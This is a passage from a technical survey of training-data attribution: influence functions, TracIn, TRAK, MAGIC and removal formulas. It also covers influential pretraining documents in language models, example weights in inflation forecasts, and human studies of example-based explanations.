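One example's contribution also becomes harder to determine, because removing an attempt changes the parameters, and the changed model then generates different attempts. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an example's effect by rerunning the rest of training with newly generated data. In a simulated moon landing, some examples looked harmful over a short period of training but helped in the long run.

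In two robot simulations, accounting for the change in later data barely changed how well the estimates matched actual retraining. However, the test covered only two rounds of training, and even the best estimates had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the measured effects. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves that when a learner influences its own future data, replaying the recorded data is not, in general, enough to determine an example's full effect.

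### Mathematical proofs found by AI

In September 2026, AI agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that another model then translated it into the proof-checking language Lean. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI gave them results that other agents had found along the way, including a solution to a related problem about fluids without friction. They combined known ideas into a proof that did not exist before, so such models can do more than replay their training data.

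None of this contradicts the averaging theorems, which describe how the output for a single query depends on the training run. For a language model, that output is the set of probabilities for one token. The agents that solved the problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, and they could run programs and read one another's messages. Even if a sum over training examples gives the probabilities for each of those tokens exactly, that does not limit what a long series of such predictions can achieve.

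## Experiments that remove training examples

An example's weight can be very different from the effect of removing it, as we saw with the least-squares line. For least squares, a formula connects the two, so we can calculate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

### Removing one example from a regression

Fit a least-squares line to all the examples and call its prediction $f(x)$. Then fit a second line without example $i$ and call its prediction $f_{-i}(x)$. Now put the example back, but change its label to whatever the second line predicts at its input. The example then lies exactly on the second line, so it adds no error there, and the second line is still the best fit. Removing the example therefore has the same effect as changing its label from $y_i$ to $f_{-i}(x_i)$. The example weights tell us exactly what a change of label does:

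$$f_{-i}(x)-f(x)=w_i(x)\,\big(f_{-i}(x_i)-y_i\big)$$

The right-hand side still contains the unknown $f_{-i}(x_i)$, but we can find it by setting $x=x_i$. The weight $w_i(x_i)$, which an example has in the prediction at its own input, is called its leverage, $h_i$. With $r_i=y_i-f(x_i)$ for the residual, solving gives

$$f_{-i}(x)-f(x)=-\frac{w_i(x)\,r_i}{1-h_i}$$

So removing an example lowers the prediction by the example's weight times its residual, divided by one minus its leverage. The same argument works for ridge regression.

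This explains the earlier result for the three-point data. The line passes through all three points, so every residual is zero. Removing any one point therefore leaves the prediction at 3, even though their weights are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3.

If we change the last label from 2 to 4, the points no longer lie on a line, and the prediction becomes 5.67.

| Input | Label | Weight | Weight × label | Residual | Leverage | Removal effect |
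|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 | +1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | −2.67 |

Input 0 adds nothing to the sum, but removing it raises the prediction to 7. Input 1 adds 0.33 to the sum, but removing it also raises the prediction, because its label lies below the line and was pulling the line down. An example's weight can't substitute for its removal effect, or vice versa, because the weight measures how the prediction would change if the label were different, while the removal effect measures how it would change if the example were missing.

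### Influence functions

Neural networks have no such exact formula, and retraining one for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore adapted an estimate from robust statistics. Suppose we count example $i$ slightly more heavily in the training loss. The best parameters then shift a little, and calculus gives the direction and speed of the shift. Removing the example means reducing its share of the average loss from $1/n$ to zero, so we multiply that speed by $-1/n$. The estimated change in the loss on the query $z$ is

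$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

Here $\nabla L(z_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, which shows how strongly the example pulls on the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse accounts for how much moving the parameters would raise the loss on the other examples, and $\nabla L(z)$ converts the resulting parameter shift into a change in the query's loss.

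For the prediction of a least-squares line, the same method gives $-w_i(x)\,r_i$, which is the removal formula without the division by $1-h_i$. In the table above, it estimates the effect of removing input 2 as −0.44, but the true effect is −2.67. The error is usually much smaller with more data, because the leverages add up to the number of coefficients, which is two for a line. With a million examples, the average leverage is two in a million.

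Koh and Liang compared influence with ordinary similarity, using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images isn't either. A score based on that product would count every training 7 as helpful for recognising a new 7, and every 1 as harmful. But according to the influence scores, many of the training 7s made the model less sure about the new one. Examples that the model fitted badly also had more influence. Koh and Liang then took a digit classifier of the same type, removed each of the 500 most influential examples in turn, and retrained it. The results closely matched the influence estimates.

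### Representer points, TracIn and TRAK

In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018), each example's score is its term in an exact sum. The method starts from the last-layer reduction described earlier, but works for any differentiable loss. With a penalty of $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$ on the last layer, the pull of the training examples and the pull of the penalty must cancel at the end of training, so the output before the final activation is

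$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\varphi(x_i)\cdot\varphi(x),\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{\ell'_i}{2\lambda n}$$

where $\varphi$ gives the learned features and $\ell'_i$ is the slope of example $i$'s loss with respect to its output. Examples with positive terms support the prediction and those with negative terms count against it. When a network mistook an antelope for a deer, the strongest negative terms came from pictures that contained antelopes alongside other animals and carried the other animal's label. That suggests a specific fault in the data that someone could fix.

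For a network that is already trained, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to copy the network's outputs. The sum then reproduced an image classifier's outputs almost perfectly. However, the refitting uses those outputs in place of the training labels, so the scores no longer depend directly on the labels. Both versions keep the features fixed, so the scores leave out any effect an example had on the features.

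TracIn gives examples credit for what happened during training. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an idealised run that uses one example per step. Each example gets credit for the fall in the query's loss at the steps that used it, so the credits add up to the total fall. For small steps this is approximately

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i,z)=\sum_{s\,:\,i\text{ used}}\epsilon_s\,\nabla\ell(z;w_s)\cdot\nabla\ell(z_i;w_s)$$

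TracIn uses the same sum as the path kernel, but applies it to the query's loss instead of its output. In practice, Pruthi and colleagues compute it from a few saved versions of the network rather than from every training step. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that TracIn keeps the training set fixed, while the earlier methods define influence through changes to it.

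*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a linear model whose features are its own gradients. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the output for the query, compressed by a random projection to a few thousand numbers, and let $G$ hold the compressed gradients of all the training examples. For a classifier, the score of example $i$ is

$$\big[g(x)\,(G'G)^{-1}g(x_i)'\big]\,(1-p_i)$$

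where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to that example's correct label. The bracket is the least-squares example weight, with gradients as features, and $1-p_i$ plays the part of the residual. TRAK is thus the removal formula again, without the leverage, and it averages the two factors over several trained networks. Its accuracy depends on how well a linear model describes the network near its trained state.

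People have often tested such scores by hiding wrong labels in the training data. Pruthi and colleagues changed a tenth of the labels in a set of small photographs and ranked each example by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, while the same share of the rankings from influence functions and representer points contained less than half. A score that finds wrong labels is useful for cleaning data, but it may not predict what retraining would do, because wrongly labelled examples stand out in many ways.

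### What influence functions estimate in a deep network

The formula for influence functions assumes that training has reached the single best set of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and co-authors called influence functions fragile after finding that the formula's estimates for deep networks often disagreed with the results of retraining.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, confirmed the disagreement and identified its causes. They trained several networks on handwritten digits, then removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table shows the correlation between the estimated change in test loss and the change produced by each of three procedures.

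| Network | Retrain from scratch | Retrain from the trained parameters | Adjust the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations are rough because they rest on only 20 removals per network, but the first two columns show no consistent agreement. The procedure in the last column starts from the trained network and makes it fit the chosen example worse, while penalising changes to its parameters and to its predictions on the training set. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function.

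Retraining gives a different result for several reasons. A network has many equally good solutions, so retraining from scratch can reach a different one. The term that practitioners add to the Hessian to make it invertible also, in effect, keeps the parameters near their current values. And most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training changes them even with no example removed. Errors from the linear approximation and from inverting the Hessian approximately were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

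Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and so are not fragile. This is a good defence of using them to find mislabelled or unusual examples. It is less helpful to a patient who wants to know whether a diagnostic model would have given her a different diagnosis if the hospital had never collected certain records. Answering her would require predicting the results of retraining, which the estimates did not do in these tests.

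### Scoring the scores

The standard test is now the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw hundreds of random subsets of the training data and retrain the model on each. For every query, they add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset and check whether models trained on subsets with higher totals produced higher outputs. The score is the rank correlation between totals and outputs, averaged over queries. It ranges from about 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect method.

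In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 400 retrained models, using GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved versions of the network | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | The final network | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final network, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

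EK-FAC and TrackStar are influence functions that simplify the Hessian in different ways. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes no such simplification. It works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the final output would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 and earlier methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a larger language model, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing.

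These results show that the problems raised by the fragility argument came largely from the shortcuts used to calculate the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. Extrapolating from that change works very well for small removals, even in deep networks. MAGIC's accuracy does fall when more data are removed, because the response is no longer linear.

Part of MAGIC's lead also comes from the form of the test. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the starting parameters and the order of the data the same in every retraining, so only the removed examples differ. The other methods predict the average result over many random training runs, so they can't predict the quirks of one particular run. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much such randomness matters. If its variance is $\lambda$ times the variance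 due to the choice of subset, and researchers average $R$ retrainings per subset, a correlation of $\rho$ shrinks to

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

For the image classifier tested, $\lambda$ was typically 3.43. Even a perfect predictor of the average would score only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset, and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, $\lambda$ was much smaller, at 0.39. Averaging EK-FAC over ten models and the outcomes over five retrainings raised its score to 0.464, better than 0.26 but still far from 1.

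The effect of removing a single example is even harder to measure. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to test estimates for 50 training examples on GPT-2, because each removal had to be repeated with 50 random seeds. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that, because of this randomness, a method that agrees better with leave-one-out results is not necessarily better at finding relevant documents.

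The accurate method, MAGIC, also takes a lot of computation. Each query needs about three to five times as much as training the model, and the method only works if the training procedure responds smoothly to small changes in the data. But it can already be useful for changing a model. Quirke and colleagues used it to find the training tokens that most improved a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to questions about biosecurity. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

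### Examples that can replace each other

An example can be important even if removing it has no effect, however precisely that effect is measured. Suppose a training set contains two copies of the only document that states a certain fact. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, but the model could not reproduce the fact if both were deleted. Pruthi and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer TracIn, which credits both copies.

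The same thing happens with the three-point data. When we trained $y=wx$ from zero, the examples contributed 0, 0.6 and 2.4 to the prediction of 3. If we retrain without any one of them, the prediction is still 3. If we remove inputs 1 and 2 together, only the input 0 is left, which can't move $w$, so the prediction drops to zero. The contributions divide up the credit for the prediction in one training run, and they don't measure how the prediction would change if we retrained without some of the examples.

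*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case with four groups of examples, where a model succeeds only if its training data include group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. Removing any one group from the full data has no effect. Adding up these zero effects predicts that removing groups 1 and 2 together would also have no effect, but the model would then fail. Assigning a single number to each group cannot fully describe this behaviour.

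### Influential documents in language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied EK-FAC to language models with up to about 50 billion parameters. Following the reply to the fragility argument, they treated their scores as estimates for the adjusted network, not for a retrained one. They found that the influential text for larger models was more abstractly related to the query and shared fewer words with it.

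*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. Two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The researchers scored 5 million of the training documents by their influence on these answers. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

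| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The data did contain some answers to the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of only part of the 5 million documents found answers to individual steps, in documents that ranked below the top 500. The highly ranked documents more often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly shared few influential documents.

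Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers. They acknowledge that the 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, and that the full set might contain rare documents that matter far more, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Contrary to their expectations, influence in the larger model was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts. The influence scores also ignore fine-tuning and the attention layers. They checked the method by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data, where removing the most influential documents reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

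Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested more directly whether highly ranked examples contain what the model needed. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern or mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. For cases that only the model trained on the full data got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. To isolate the pattern, they ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a matching wrong one. With the best method for each case, the share from the removed set was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and 26% for facts learned from Wikipedia. A plain keyword search always found relevant sentences for the reflexives.

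Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to continue "The boy hurt" with "himself". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. This could mean that the scores are poor, or that the model learned facts partly from indirect evidence. The retraining gives some support to the second explanation. The model trained on the full data got about 660 of the tested facts right, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still got roughly 400 of those right. Some of these will be good guesses, since the test was multiple choice and a model can learn which answers are common.

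These results don't fit the idea that a model relies on its closest examples. For the question (7 − 4) × 7, documents containing "7 − 4 = 3" are obvious neighbours, but they ranked below documents that worked through different numbers. The higher-ranked documents are close only by the similarity the network has learned, and a search for the question's own numbers would miss many of them. The idea fits factual questions better, since the answer often appears among the top documents. Even so, if the small Wikipedia model were asked for the capital of France, typically only about two of the ten most influential sentences would mention both Paris and France.

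## Whether example weights help people understand predictions

Economic forecasting offers the best case for reading example weights, because its training examples are periods of history that economists already know. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues forecast US inflation, growth and unemployment using 252 quarters of data, from 1961 to early 2024. They use 1,732 predictors, made from 245 economic and financial series by adding past values and moving averages. A list of the predictors' contributions is long, and it is hard to interpret even for a linear model because so many predictors move together. A list of quarters is much shorter, and an analyst can plot the weights over time. If the weights peak in 1979, an economist will think of the second oil crisis.

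In a policy note on the method, Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel point out that forecasters already argue this way, by comparing the present with past episodes. They consider lack of transparency a major obstacle to using machine learning in central banks, and expect the weights to help.

### Measures borrowed from investment

Once they have the weights, which come from the identities for trees, ridge regression and a network's last layer, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues treat them like the holdings in an investment portfolio. An investor can put money into an asset or bet against it, and a model can likewise give a past quarter a positive or a negative weight. Four numbers summarise the portfolio:

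- Concentration is the share of the total absolute weight that falls on the most heavily weighted 5% of examples. Equal weights would give 5%.
- Leverage is the sum of all the weights. It is 1 for any average.
- The short position is the sum of the negative weights. It is zero for any average.
- Turnover adds up the absolute changes in the weights from each forecast to the next.

The three-point data illustrate these measures. Because there are only three examples, concentration here means the top example's share of the weight. Turnover is how much the weights change as the query moves from 2 to 3.

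| Measure | Gaussian kernel smoother | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 81% | 57% |
| Leverage | 1 | 1 |
| Short position | 0 | −0.67 |
| Turnover | 0.46 | 1.00 |

High concentration means that a forecast depends on a few events, which is risky if those events are poor guides. Very low concentration isn't reassuring either, because equal weights across all of history don't identify any period as more relevant than another. Turnover is also ambiguous. Large changes make sense in a crisis, but they look suspicious if a model gives most of the weight to the late 1970s in one quarter and to 1997 in the next.

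### The inflation forecast for the third quarter of 2020

The models that forecast inflation for the third quarter of 2020 were trained on data up to the end of 2019. Their latest inputs came from the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic had just shut down much of the economy. Inflation was 4.5%, but every model predicted less, some as low as −5%. The table gives the measures for this forecast, except for turnover, which covers all forecasts from 2020 to early 2024.

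| Model | Concentration | Leverage | Short position | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 51% | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |
| Boosted trees | 49% | 1.00 | 0 | 13 |
| Neural network | 35% | 3.18 | −0.13 | 16 |
| Phillips-curve network | 18% | 0.43 | −2.41 | 27 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 22% | 0.99 | −2.42 | 90 |
| Ridge regression | 16% | 1.00 | −5.27 | 98 |
| Factor model | 16% | 1.00 | −18.78 | 265 |

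(The Phillips-curve network has a structure based on an economic theory that links inflation to expectations and to spare capacity. The factor model is a linear regression on past inflation and a few summaries of the other series.)

The weights show where the forecasts went wrong. The machine learning models put too much weight on the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, especially the last quarter of 2008, when oil prices had also fallen sharply. The crash of 2020 did not reduce inflation as that crisis had. The ordinary neural network gave a weight of over 20% to the first quarter of 2009 and nearly 10% to the last quarter of 2001, and its leverage of 3.18 magnified the effect of these quarters.

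Ridge regression and the Phillips-curve network also wrongly gave large negative weights to the inflation surge of the late 1970s, as if early 2020 were its opposite, so the high inflation of the 1970s lowered their forecasts. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that an analyst who removed the implausible contributions would have brought both forecasts back above zero.

This is a real gain in understanding. An economist can argue about whether a pandemic resembles a banking crisis, but can hardly argue about 1,732 coefficients. Still, the correction is easier to make in hindsight. Only one quarter earlier, the boosted trees had correctly predicted a sharp fall in inflation by putting most of their weight on the last quarter of 2008 and the first quarters of 2009 and 2015. An analyst who had ruled out the financial crisis as a guide would have spoiled that forecast. The weights identify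 the historical comparison behind a forecast, but the analyst has to decide from other knowledge whether the comparison is a good one. (Striking out a contribution also isn't the same as retraining the model without those quarters, as the removal experiments showed.)

The same difficulty came up in 2021, when inflation began to rise. The Phillips-curve network and kernel ridge regression gave weight to the 1970s and predicted high inflation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that by mid-2021 an analyst who saw these weights would have had quantitative support for expecting high inflation to return. But the same analyst would also have seen ridge regression give more weight to the low-inflation 2010s. The ordinary neural network predicted a sharp fall in inflation for the second quarter, and its forecast was wrong by 7.5 points.

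No single model's comparisons were best throughout, either. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compare each model's typical forecast errors with those of a simple model that uses only the last four values of inflation. From 2020 to early 2024, the boosted trees' errors were 20% smaller than the simple model's, and the Phillips-curve network's were 36% larger. With 2020 left out, the Phillips-curve network did best, with errors 10% smaller than the simple model's, and the boosted trees were about level with the simple model. Some of the models also put a lot of weight on earlier periods of rising interest rates, which led them to predict a significant contraction in 2022 that did not happen.

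The comparison with history suits some of these models much better than others. In the factor model, the negative weights sum to −18.78 and all the weights sum to 1, so the positive weights sum to 19.78. The forecast is a small difference between two large totals, and no single quarter explains much of it. "This looks like 2008" is a fair summary of the calculation for the forest and the boosted trees, because they have no negative weights here and put about half the weight on 5% of the quarters.

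Even this favourable case has two gaps. Nobody has worked out error bands for the weights, which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list as future work, so an analyst can't tell whether a peak in 1979 would still appear with a slightly different sample. And the evidence consists of worked cases, most of them interpreted after the outcome was known, with no test of whether forecasters who see the weights make better forecasts than those who don't.

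The method's usefulness also depends on the kind of data. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write that it "leads nowhere in some contexts", such as large cross-sectional data sets, which describe many people, firms or houses instead of one economy over time. These examples have no natural order, so a graph of their weights has no shape to interpret. There are also far more of them, and few readers know anything about any particular one, whereas people in a central bank remember periods such as 2008.

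### Using the weights as a warning

A computer can also put the weights to use without anyone reading them. Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*, used them to flag unreliable estimates of US corporate bond prices. Many of these bonds trade less than once a day, so their fair price is often unclear. The researchers, who work at the investment company BlackRock, trained a random forest to predict how far the next trade would be from the previous day's closing price. For each new prediction, they then averaged the forest's errors on its training examples, using the example weights for that prediction:

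$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,\big|y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big|$$

A high score means that the forest fitted the most heavily weighted trades badly. A bank can calculate it before knowing the true price. On trades from the three months after the training period, the average error rose steadily with the score. One very inaccurate prediction had a score of 36.67, about twice the average training error of 18.27, and an accurate one had a score of 7.23. Rosaler and colleagues picked these two cases as illustrations, so the steady rise over the test period is better evidence that the score helps predict errors. A bank would also want to know whether it predicts them better than simpler warnings, such as disagreement among the trees.

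The score doesn't reliably show when a query is far outside the data, because a forest's weights don't fade with distance. In the miniature forest for the three-point data, the query 1,000 falls into the same leaves as the query 3, so it gets the same weights and the same score. Rosaler and colleagues partly make up for this by plotting the highly weighted trades on the features that matter most for the prediction. In the inaccurate case, those trades lay at the edge of the data, where there were few other trades.

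The full set of weights would be much less practical than the score as an explanation for a person. Reproducing a typical prediction closely took about 500 of the 7,500 training trades, and more when the forest predicted only whether the price would rise or fall. No trader will read through 500 past trades, but the score condenses them into one number.

### Testing examples on people

Controlled studies have mostly shown people a few training examples similar to the query, usually without weights, and often for a network that does not calculate its predictions from neighbours. The results therefore show whether similar examples help people. That help is necessary but not sufficient for the averaging view to be useful as an explanation.

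In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare several kinds of explanation for models of images, text, audio and sensor data. The workers preferred examples for every task except judging whether a text is positive or negative, where they preferred to see the important words marked. But a person can like an explanation without learning anything useful from it.

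*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) measured performance instead. Its 320 participants saw an image, the label a classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw either a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that mattered most, or the three training images with the predicted label that were most similar to the image in the network's features. One type of heat map was a control that marked the most prominent object and ignored the classifier. The table shows each group's average accuracy, with at least 30 people per group.

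| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Varied objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People did best with the nearest examples on the varied images, and the lead over GradCAM and the control heat map was statistically significant. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with the nearest examples than with no explanation.

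The examples came from the predicted class, so they were useful when people could see that the query didn't belong with them. When the classifier mistook another bird for a lorikeet, the three example lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the query lacked. With dogs, the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and most people couldn't tell the difference.

The mix of images also affects these figures. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, meaning slightly altered to make the classifier fail. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group managed with dogs. In such a test, anything that makes people more trusting lowers their score. When Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen left out the adversarial images and counted the others in proportion to how often each kind occurs in practice,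 the result for dogs reversed. People with nearest examples reached 82.9%, more than any other group, while automatically accepting or rejecting labels by the classifier's confidence gave 81.1%. Nearest examples can therefore help people judge a classifier that is usually right, even if they do harm when it is usually wrong.

They also used the varied images to test 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw nearest examples averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw heat maps averaged 68.0%. These groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the difference is in the same direction as for the lay participants.

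### When the classifier really does use neighbours

In the 2021 study, the examples illustrated the prediction but had no part in making it. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested a kNN classifier, which uses examples to make its predictions. The classifier used a trained network's features and k = 20. Its accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original network's on varied images and within 0.4 points on bird images. People who used it saw up to five of the neighbours that had voted for the predicted label.

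This genuine nearest-neighbour explanation did not help people judge whether labels were correct. The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each method and type of image, and half of the labels they judged were wrong. With varied images, people who saw the neighbours were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for people who used the original network without an explanation. With birds, the figures were 64.8% and 65.5%. People who saw the neighbours also rejected fewer of the wrong bird labels, 33% compared with 41% for people without an explanation.

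These comparisons aren't perfectly fair, since each group judged a different classifier's predictions on different images. That may be why the result for varied images contradicts the 2021 study, where everyone judged the same classifier. A comparison using only a third classifier avoids this problem. That classifier took the 50 nearest images, ranked them again by how well five small patches matched the query, and drew boxes around the matching patches. With birds, it helped people to see what made the images similar. Those who saw the boxes were right 69.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for those who saw the same images without boxes. With varied images, the boxes made no significant difference.

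People who saw the boxes rejected 53% of the wrong bird labels, but they accepted only 86% of the correct ones, compared with 90% for people who saw no explanation.

### Persuasion and better decisions

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review of the field, also concludes that examples and rules are persuasive and often increase people's reliance on a model even when it is wrong. In a 2021 study of over 1,500 participants by Gagan Bansal and others, which the review cites, explanations in general made people more likely to accept a model's decisions, including incorrect ones.

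*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) summarises mixed results for decisions based on tabular data. In a study of income prediction, people who saw examples were more accurate than people without AI when the AI was right. In a study of stock trading, a confident but wrong AI misled people more often when it came with examples than with other kinds of explanation.

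Cau and Spano asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw only an AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction with one of four kinds of explanation, including similar past cases. Only counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the application that would have reversed the prediction, improved accuracy. Participants found these harder to understand than the other kinds, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them.

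None of the image studies asked people to predict the model's output for a new input, which would be a more direct test of whether they understand the model. A person can spot a wrong bird label by comparing photographs, without learning anything about how the classifier works.

### Examples without counterexamples

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) had already warned in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that typical examples give people an incomplete picture. Suppose a data set contains many photographs of dogs on grass and a few of dogs in snow. The most typical examples will all show grass, so a reader could conclude that every photograph does. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore also selects "criticisms", examples that the typical ones do not represent.

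It finds them with a kernel. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the data and $z_1,\dots,z_m$ the typical examples. For any input $x$, the method compares its average similarity to each group:

$$g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m K(x,z_j)$$

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's method chooses typical examples so that, overall, a point's average similarity to them matches its average similarity to the full dataset as closely as possible. It then looks for criticisms among the points where the gap between these two averages is still large. A picture of a dog in snow has a large gap because it resembles several pictures in the dataset but none of the typical examples. In a pilot study, people found the combination of typical examples and criticisms useful for understanding and reasoning about the data, though Kim, Khanna and Koyejo present this only as a first test.

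Their warning applies to the nearest-neighbour displays. If 11 of the 20 neighbours are one species of bird and 9 are another, the display shows five birds of the first species and a confidence of 55%, but none of the nine photographs that count against the prediction. In one case from the 2022 study, the classifier mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw its nearest neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw the images with matched patches rejected it. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that those images worked better partly because they were more varied and gave people more evidence against a wrong label.

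A complete list of example weights includes the examples that count against the prediction, but shortening the list to the strongest supporting examples removes them.

### Which examples to show

The weights themselves were most useful when a few examples made up much of the total weight and the reader already knew something about each of them. The tree-based inflation forecasts meet both conditions, and the bond prices meet neither. The bird example shows that a short list of examples is not enough if people can't recognise the differences that matter.

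When there are too many examples to read, the choice of which ones to show can matter as much as the accuracy of the weights. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) treats this choice as a separate problem. Methods that estimate influence rank the entire training set, but the paper evaluates selections of only 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples, since a person could read that many.

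*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours chosen to be more representative of their class. People who didn't know the subject were better at spotting wrong labels when they saw the representative neighbours, and they decided faster, in 12.9 seconds on average instead of 15.7. They did not trust the system more or feel more satisfied, and when the label was wrong, they rated the representative examples as slightly less helpful (3.11 compared with 3.27). An accurate list of the highest-weighted examples may therefore be less useful to a reader than a list chosen for teaching.

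Error rates in these studies were also far higher than most people would accept in practice. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), 96 people judged labels for handwritten digits in a familiar and an unfamiliar script, with three nearest examples for each, and 43% of the labels were wrong. The dog study showed how much the error rate can matter, so benefits or harms measured at such high rates may not hold for a system that rarely fails.

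Another approach keeps the example but explains how it differs from the query. House valuers do this when they start from the sale price of a similar house and adjust it for a missing garage or an extra bedroom. *Comparables XAI* (2026) does the same for model predictions, linking a real example to the query through a series of hypothetical cases. The series shows which differences matter and by how much, which a weight alone does not. Participants were willing to consider a close hypothetical case instead of a more distant real one, but they trusted the hypothetical case somewhat less.

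## Whether rewriting a model explains it or only renames it

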